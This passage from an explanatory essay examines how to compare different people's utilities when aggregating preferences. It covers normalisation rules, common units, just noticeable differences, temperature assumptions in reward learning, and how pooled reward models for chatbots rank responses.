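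| Equal range over all plans | Y | X | X |
| Equal variance, with plans weighted equally | Y | X | X |
| Equal range over the Pareto frontier | Y | Y | X |

If we add a terrible plan that nobody wants, the first two methods switch from the compromise to Ben's favourite of the original three plans. Measuring the range over the frontier avoids this. But if Ben wants the terrible plan, adding it lowers Ana's weight under every method, because she has more to lose from Ben getting his way.

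Gonczarowski and Segev prove that this is the only rule that satisfies six conditions. Four are fairly mild: improvements for everyone must reduce inefficiency, people's names mustn't matter, a gamble's inefficiency must be the average over its results, and some plan must have an inefficiency of zero. The fifth requires differences in inefficiency to stay the same when one considers several identical copies of a society together. The sixth, a weakened independence condition, says that removing plans can't change the differences in inefficiency between the remaining plans, as long as each person's best and worst outcomes on the frontier stay the same.

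The rule gives each plan a number that is unique except for the choice of one unit, which is the same for every society. Gonczarowski and Segev can therefore say, for example, that when objects are handed out without money, no truthful method based only on people's rankings has a worst case more than 28% better than letting people pick in random order. Because the rule uses only preferences, it must weight Ana and Ben equally if their preferences are mirror images, even if one of them would be devastated to lose and the other mildly annoyed.

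According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, every normalisation that respects unanimous preferences and isn't a dictatorship also sometimes gives people a reason to lie about their preferences. If Ana knows that the robot equalises ranges and is about to move her from 10 to 5, she can act as though the middle outcome were as bad as the worst, so that her loss counts as 1 instead of 0.5.

### A unit outside anyone's head

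Caradonna and Raines ask when it is consistent to treat several people's utilities as having the same unit. Their answer is that there must be a single way of changing outcomes that adds the same amount to everyone's utility, whatever the starting point:

u(φ_t(x)) = u(x) + t, for every person

Here φ_t(x) is outcome x after the planner adds t units of some quantity, such as money. Adding 2 units and then 3 must have the same effect as adding 5 at once. If an extra pound always adds 1 to both Ana's utility and Ben's, the pound is a common unit. The quantity can also be a shift in probabilities, or a percentage increase in everything a household consumes.

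Once a planner chooses a unit that works for everyone, each person's utility is fixed up to an added constant. Caradonna and Raines then prove that a planner who uses only comparisons of differences in this unit, and otherwise satisfies Arrow's conditions and treats people symmetrically, must add up the utilities.

Suppose a gamble gives Ana and Ben the same prize, which is £0, £10 or £100. With £0 at 0 and £100 at 1, the £10 prize is worth 0.5 to Ana and 0.1 to Ben. At least three units are possible:

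- The planner moves one percentage point of probability from £0 to £100. This adds 0.01 to both utilities, so the range-normalised utilities already share a unit, and adding them is relative utilitarianism.
- The planner moves one percentage point from £0 to £10. This adds 0.005 to Ana's utility and 0.001 to Ben's, so Ben's utility needs five times the weight of Ana's. The result is one of Harsanyi's weighted sums.
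- The planner multiplies the probabilities of £10 and £100 by the same factor and takes the difference from the probability of £0. This multiplies both expected utilities by that factor, so it adds the same amount to their logarithms. Adding logarithms ranks plans in the same order as multiplying utilities, which gives the Nash product with £0 as the reference point.

The choice of unit can change the decision. The next table compares giving each person a guaranteed £10 with giving each a 25% chance of £100.

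| Rule | £10 for certain | 25% chance of £100 |
|---|---|---|
| Relative utilitarianism | 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 |
| Sum with five times the weight for Ben | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.25 + 1.25 = 1.5 |
| Nash product | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 |

So these rules, often presented as rivals, agree that one should add utilities in a common unit but disagree about which unit to use. When people's preferences over gambles are varied enough, the only other possibilities are mixtures of units that shift probability by a fixed amount and units that multiply it.

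The framework also shows when no common unit exists. A common unit requires that, at every outcome, some small change benefits everyone equally. If the robot considers only gambles between blocking Ana's street and blocking Ben's, every shift in probability helps one of them and hurts the other, so there is no common unit until the robot also considers something they both want more of.

Caradonna and Raines show that even the standard money measures of welfare can lack a common unit across households. In their example, two taxes raise the same revenue from three households. Adding the money measures gives a total loss of 1.55 for the first tax and 1.31 for the second, so the second looks better. Utilities measured in percentage increases in everything a household consumes do have a common unit, and adding those gives losses of 0.65 and 0.88, so the first tax looks better.

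This lets a planner reject some sums as incoherent, but it doesn't select one of the coherent ones. Caradonna and Raines say that choosing between units takes further economic or moral considerations, and that comparable utilities needn't reflect what people feel. An extra percentage point of chance of getting £100 may relieve Ana and leave Ben no happier, though both prefer to have it. The planner has to decide whether to count it as the same gain for both. Gonczarowski and Segev get a unique answer from the same sort of preferences because their conditions fix which two outcomes anchor each person's scale, and therefore how one person's gains compare with another's.

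### Asking people for ratings

Having everyone rate the outcomes from 0 to 100 doesn't make them use the scale in the same way. One person may give scores between 0 and 10 and another between 90 and 100. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) make this point in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* about research on computer-written text, where the usual method is to average people's ratings and declare the system with the highest average the best.

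If both people rate everything, this mismatch doesn't affect the ranking, because it adds the same amount to one person's score for every system, but a mismatch in the range of their ratings does. If Ana's ratings run from 40 to 60 and Ben's from 0 to 100, his preferences have five times the influence of hers, and we can't tell from the ratings whether he cares more or just uses more of the scale. Variance normalisation, which subtracts each person's mean and divides by their standard deviation, isn't guaranteed to fix this, according to Ethayarajh and Jurafsky.

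Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a sufficient condition from the computer scientist Craig Boutilier: everyone must agree on which outcomes are best and worst, and must assign the same utility to each of the two. Range normalisation only makes the highest and lowest numbers equal across people, so Ana's best outcome can still be Ben's worst. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky think translation could meet the condition if researchers showed every rater a correct translation and an incorrect one to mark the ends of the scale. They don't think story writing could, because good stories differ too much. Even for translation, two raters can both give the perfect version 100 and the useless one 0 when only one of them needs to read the document, so equal scores don't guarantee equal utilities.

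## Treating equal choice noise as equal stakes

Much reward learning puts people on a common scale by assuming that everyone has the same temperature, without asking for ratings or rescaling anyone's range. This assumption also normalises rewards, with each person's choice noise as the unit, and it gives more weight to people who choose consistently.

Write βᵢ for person i's true inverse temperature and Gᵢ for what they would lose under some plan. Their choices reveal only the product βᵢGᵢ. An analyst who sets everyone's inverse temperature to 1 mistakes this product for the loss itself, so the total over several people comes out as

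fitted total loss = β₁G₁ + β₂G₂ + …

Suppose Ana and Ben would each lose 3 if a park closed, and β is 1 for Ana and 0.5 for Ben. The analyst records losses of 3 and 1.5. Ben's loss counts half as much as Ana's because his choices are harder to predict, although nobody chose that weighting. This is equivalent to using Harsanyi's weighted sum with each person's weight equal to their β.

We have little reason to expect β to be the same for everyone. Zhu and colleagues needed three temperatures for a single species of stork, although the differences could instead mean that some birds had less at stake.

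### Which street the robot should block

The reward gap between Ana's two routes is about twice her temperature, and Ben's gap is about equal to his temperature. If their temperatures are equal, Ana has more to lose, so the robot should block Ben's street. If Ben's temperature is four times Ana's, his gap is about twice hers, and the robot should block Ana's street instead. Their choices are the same in both cases, so the robot can't tell from them whose loss would be larger.

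Putting probabilities on the temperatures doesn't settle the question either. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to Ben's temperature being four times Ana's and to its being a quarter of hers. Measured in units of Ana's temperature, her loss is 2 and his is either 4 or 0.25, for an average of 2.125, so the robot blocks Ana's street. Measured in units of Ben's temperature, his loss is 1 and hers is either 0.5 or 8, for an average of 4.25, so it blocks Ben's.

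The equal-temperature rule is also easy to exploit. If Ben learns how the robot estimates losses, he can start taking his short route on 95% of mornings, giving up only a few errands. His fitted gap then rises from 1 to about 3, which is more than Ana's.

### One person, one just noticeable difference

Some economists defend this unit. In psychology, the just noticeable difference, or jnd, is the smallest change that someone detects with a given reliability, usually 75%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 75% preference means log-odds of about 1.1, so a jnd of reward is about 1.1 times the person's temperature. Ana's two routes are then about 1.8 jnds apart and Ben's about 0.9. A different threshold would change both numbers by the same factor, so under this model counting jnds gives the same answer as assuming equal temperatures.

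The idea goes back to the economist Francis Edgeworth. In *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), he suggested as a practical axiom, without trying to prove it, that "Just-perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable." On this axiom, if one pleasure is n times as many increments above zero as another, giving it to one person is worth as much as giving the smaller pleasure to n people. Later economists usually cite the version in his 1881 book, *Mathematical Psychics*. According to *Edgeworth’s exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025), he wanted to make utilitarianism an exact science based on psychophysics and evolutionary biology.

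In 1952 Leo Goodman and Harry Markowitz made a similar proposal for social choice. They assumed that each person can tell apart only a limited number of levels of preference, and that moving a person up one level counts the same, whoever the person is.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng gave an argument for the principle in 1975. It starts from the premise that society should prefer a change if at least half the people noticeably prefer it and nobody noticeably prefers the opposite. Now suppose that two people gain exactly one jnd, the most they can gain without noticing, and two others lose exactly one. If the gains were slightly larger, society would have to approve, and if the losses were slightly larger, it would have to object. At the boundary it must be indifferent. Take two such changes in a row:

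1. Ana and Ben each gain one jnd, and Cleo and Dan each lose one.
2. Ana and Cleo each gain one jnd, and Ben and Dan each lose one.

Ana ends up two jnds better off and Dan two worse off, while Ben and Cleo are back where they started. Society was indifferent to both steps, so two jnds for Ana must be worth the same as two for Dan. The same holds for any other pair, so society should maximise the total number of jnds.

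Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, reach the same conclusion from an axiom about one person at a time. In their model, person i prefers x to y only if

uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y) > δᵢ

where δᵢ is the person's jnd. The model comes from the psychologist Duncan Luce, who pointed out that nobody can taste one extra grain of sugar in a cup of coffee, even though enough grains will turn a bitter cup into a sweet one. The thresholds work like the marks on a ruler. If x is more than four jnds above y, and y is at most two above z, then the gap between x and y is the larger one.

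Their axiom, Consistency, states that when a change affects only one person, society prefers it exactly when that person does. Society has a threshold of its own, δ₀. A gain of exactly δᵢ is on the edge of what person i notices, so it must also be on the edge of what society notices, which makes it worth exactly δ₀. This is true for every person, whatever the others have, so the gains add up:

social utility = constant + sum over people of (δ₀ / δᵢ) × uᵢ

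The paper's abstract describes the weights as proportional to people's jnds, but the theorem uses the inverse. Ng compared the two results in 2024 and argues that they are the same in substance. Ng's sum has no weights only because Ng measures everyone's utility in jnds from the start.

The rule fits some common moral views. Argenziano and Gilboa point out that a disabled driver is likely to notice every extra 100 metres between the parking space and the door, while another driver may not, so the rule gives the disabled driver the nearer space. It also supports progressive taxation if a starving person notices the first dollar's worth of bread and someone who consumes $500 a day doesn't notice an extra dollar.

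Argenziano and Gilboa overstate their result when they say that data on people's choices are enough to compare their utilities. Multiplying uᵢ and δᵢ by ten changes none of person i's choices, just as scaling reward and temperature together leaves choice probabilities unchanged. Argenziano and Gilboa use this freedom when they set every δᵢ to 1. The comparison between people comes from the half of Consistency that requires society to be indifferent to any change too small for the affected person to notice. They acknowledge that without this requirement, many other weights would be possible, as would rules that don't add utilities.

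A robot has no obvious reason to treat a choice rate below the usual 75% threshold as indifference. Ben takes his short route 73% of the time, and with a thousand mornings of data, a robot can be confident that he prefers it. By the 75% standard, however, he is indifferent between his two routes, so if nobody else were affected, the robot should see nothing wrong with blocking the short one every day for a year.

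Ng supports the result but points out that Consistency assumes people care only about their own private goods, which rules out public goods such as streets. The axiom can cover public goods if it holds other people's utility levels fixed instead of their goods, but ordinary consumer data are then not enough. Even for private goods, Ng expects market data to be too coarse to measure just-noticeable differences, so experiments would be needed.

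For particular projects, Ng recommends adding up gains and losses in money and leaving equality to taxes and subsidies. Suppose a project earns the rich $8 million and costs the poor $5 million. Taxing the rich $7 million more and giving the poor $6 million more would leave both groups $1 million better off. In the earlier example with prices, blocking Ana's street would cost her £4 and blocking Ben's would cost him £10. A robot following Ng's policy would therefore block Ana's street, whereas one counting jnds would block Ben's. The robot following Ng's policy would have to rely on someone else to compensate Ana.

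### What else makes choices noisy

The main objection to the jnd as a unit of welfare is that noise also depends on attention, skill, fatigue and familiarity. Suppose Ben's temperature doubles after a night shift, so that he takes his short route on only 62% of mornings. His fitted loss falls from 1 to 0.5, even though a blocked street adds the same distance as before and the walk is probably worse when he is tired. Someone who has just moved in and doesn't know which street is shorter would choose each about half the time, so their fitted loss would be about zero.

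Choice noise also depends on how a robot collects its data. In Ghosal and colleagues' study, the same people were much noisier when demonstrating a task than when comparing two attempts at it. If welfare were measured in units of choice noise, the same outcome would matter more to these people when they compared attempts than when they demonstrated the task.

Argenziano and Gilboa consider a related case in which two people are to share two bottles of wine, one of them exquisite. One person is a connoisseur who perceives many just-noticeable differences between the bottles, and the other perceives hardly any, so the rule gives the better bottle to the connoisseur. This seems unfair, especially if the connoisseur developed a refined taste by being rich enough to drink good wine.

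They reply by extending the model to two periods. If drinking good wine refines a person's taste, it can be worth giving the beginner some now so that both people appreciate it later. This accounts for familiarity and skill that people can acquire. But in their model, a person who has no sensitivity to good wine and can't develop it gets none in either period. The reply also doesn't help Ben after his night shift, because his noise doesn't come from an undeveloped taste.

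Edgeworth considered the objection that differences in people's capacity for pleasure come from education. He replied that hardly anyone would maintain this given what was known about heredity. He also believed that the capacity for pleasure rises with evolution, and concluded that people with more of it should generally have more means, except in a famine, when everyone should receive equal shares. Few people would now accept his reply, but if some people do perceive more jnds than others, the rule still implies that they should generally have more means.

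A better reply would be to measure everyone's just-noticeable differences under standard conditions, when they are rested, attentive and familiar with the options. This would remove much of the irrelevant noise, but a robot would have to test each person separately and could no longer infer losses from ordinary behaviour by assuming a temperature of 1. Some of the remaining differences between people could still be differences in acuity. A person who can distinguish twenty grades of toothache doesn't necessarily suffer twice as much from the worst one as a person who can distinguish ten.

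The jnd is measurable, and its defenders can fairly say that every sum needs some unit, but other units are measurable too. Caradonna and Raines base theirs on something a planner can add to an outcome, which they define without reference to anyone's preferences. A jnd has no such external standard, and two people's jnds count as equal only because their equality is assumed as an axiom.

### Pooling many people's answers

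The developers of a chatbot usually pool comparisons from many people and fit a single reward model to them. Suppose 60% of people choose response X, 40% choose Y, and nobody makes mistakes. If everyone cares by 1, the average gain from X over Y is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2

If the minority cares by 10, it is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4

The comparisons are identical, but Y is now much better on average.

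Noisy answers don't solve this problem, even if everyone has the same known temperature. At a temperature of 1, people choose X about 60% of the time if each gains 0.41 from it. They also choose it about 60% of the time if 68% of them gain 2 and the other 32% lose 10. The average gain is 0.41 in the first population and −1.84 in the second.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that such pairs of populations exist unless the probability of choosing a response is a linear function of the difference in reward. With a linear function, the average probability would give the average difference. The Bradley-Terry curve flattens at large differences, so raising a person's gain from 4 to 10 hardly changes the pooled percentage.

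Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's answers but isn't available to the reward model. They prove that when there is hidden context, no deterministic method can always rank responses by average utility, even with unlimited comparisons of every pair. In their example, a chatbot advises students on university admissions. Most of its users are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from reading about it and 20% gain 20, the average gain is 3.2 units. Four out of five answers still favour leaving it out, so the chatbot learns to mention it less.

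### How much welfare can be lost

Dividing the best policy's average reward by the chosen policy's average reward measures how much welfare a method loses. The method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all the rewards that fit the comparisons. A distortion of 10 means that the chosen policy might deliver only a tenth of the best possible average reward.

Suppose 81% of people rate X at 0.05 and Y at 0, and the other 19% rate X at 0 and Y at 1. If everyone's inverse temperature is 10, X wins 50.4% of comparisons. Its average reward is 0.04, while Y's is 0.19, so choosing X gives less than a quarter of the average reward that Y would give.

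Halpern and colleagues report bounds by Gölz and colleagues for this setting, where every reward lies between 0 and 1 and everyone has the same inverse temperature η. When η is large, a policy that always gives the response with the highest fitted Bradley-Terry reward has distortion of at least about η, and this distortion grows no faster than η². If each person contributes only one comparison, no method can get distortion below about η/2. Nash learning from human feedback reaches that limit. It looks for the policy with the best worst-case win rate against other policies, without fitting a reward.

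When η is 20, no method can guarantee more than roughly a tenth of the best possible average reward. The guarantee gets worse as people become more consistent, because they make fewer of the mistakes that show how much they care.

The bounds depend on limiting everyone's rewards to the same range. In the example, if the minority rated Y at 100 instead of 1, X would still win 50.4% of comparisons, but Y would be about 470 times better on average. If there were no limit on what the minority could gain, the distortion could be arbitrarily large. Requiring rewards to lie between 0 and 1 is therefore a strong assumption about how people's stakes compare, and so is giving everyone the same η.

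### What a single reward model ranks by

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to pooled answers ranks responses by Borda count, which is a response's average chance of winning against the other responses. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best fit, a response's average predicted chance of winning equals its actual average. The predicted average rises with the response's score, so the scores and the Borda counts must be in the same order. This is why the fitted model in Xing's example ranked B above A, even though A won most of their direct comparisons.

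The Borda count depends on how people answer. If nobody makes mistakes, each person contributes the share of other responses that they rank below the one in question. Multiplying all of Ana's utilities by ten doesn't change these shares, so her influence doesn't depend on her unit or her temperature. If answers are very noisy, the chance that person i prefers one response to another is approximately

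½ + βᵢ × (difference in reward) / 4

Averaging over people then weights each person's differences by βᵢ, as in the sum for Ana and Ben. A pooled reward model therefore approximates a vote when people choose consistently and a β-weighted sum of their differences when their choices are very noisy.

An example from Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, shows the effect of temperature. Two equally large groups rate three responses:

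| Response | Group A | Group B | Average reward | Average win rate, temperature 1 | Average win rate, temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 53.6% | 52.0% |
| Second | 1 | 9 | 5 | 51.1% | 53.4% |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 4 | 45.2% | 44.6% |

The second response has the highest average reward, but the first has the highest Borda count when the temperature is 1. Doubling everyone's temperature reverses their Borda order, because group B's large gain from the second response then counts for more.

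The choice of responses to compare also affects the ranking. Shirali and colleagues find that, when the first two responses are equally common, raising the third response's share of the comparisons from 2% to 4% changes the top-ranked response from the second to the first. This happens even with unlimited comparisons.

The Borda count also tends to favour compromises. In another of their examples, one group of users strongly prefers long summaries, an equally large group strongly prefers short ones, and a third group slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium ones, but medium summaries win 50.3% of comparisons against either. Whether this is a fault depends on the aim, because a planner who wants to avoid upsetting anyone might also choose medium summaries.

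Hidden context doesn't always distort the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count ranks responses in the same order as average utility if people's departures from the average are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each, and if that distribution meets a mild condition. In the Pell Grant example the distributions differ, because people disagree far more about the grant than about most other advice.

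They also tested the effect on a public dataset of chatbot comparisons. People had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, but the reward model's input didn't indicate which. The researchers then tested reward models on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful response higher in 3.7% of pairs, compared with 52.4% for one trained only on the helpfulness comparisons and 25.1% for one trained on both.

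Their remedy is to estimate a distribution of utilities for each response and judge the response by a value near the bottom of that distribution. In one version, this reduced the jailbreak rate to 13.4% and left accuracy on helpfulness at 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary combined model. The method helps find responses that people disagree about, but like other methods based on comparisons alone, it can't show who has more at stake.

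### A separate model for each person

Fitting a separate reward to each person avoids the problems of pooling. In the population where 68% gain 2 from X and 32% lose 10, separate models would reveal the two groups, given enough answers. But a hundred answers from each person would show only that the minority cares a lot, not whether they lose 4 or 10.

Halpern and colleagues describe less demanding methods that fit one model to each group of similar people, or describe each user by a few numbers inferred from a handful of comparisons. They also report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons from each person are enough to determine the distribution of preferences in the population. One comparison from each person isn't enough, because an even split could mean that everyone is indifferent or that half the population strongly prefers each option.

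None of this determines how one person's unit compares with another's. A separate model for each person still returns βᵢ times their true reward, plus a constant. The unknown scale βᵢ is harmless if each person gets their own chatbot, but a shared decision, such as which street to block, is no easier than before.

Shirali and colleagues recommend that a chatbot serving everyone should maximise the average reward across types of user. They prove that weighted sums, with or without an added constant, are the only ways of combining rewards that give the same ranking of responses for every set of rewards that fits the data. They choose equal weights because unequal ones would need a strong justification. But their model uses the same choice curve for every type, which fixes everyone's temperature in advance. If types differ in temperature, equal weights on the fitted rewards are unequal weights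 on the true ones. If the temperatures are unknown, each type's reward can be multiplied by its own positive number and still fit that type's answers. The ordinary average can then rank responses differently depending on those numbers, and the only weighted sums that always give the same ranking are those that put all the weight on a single type.
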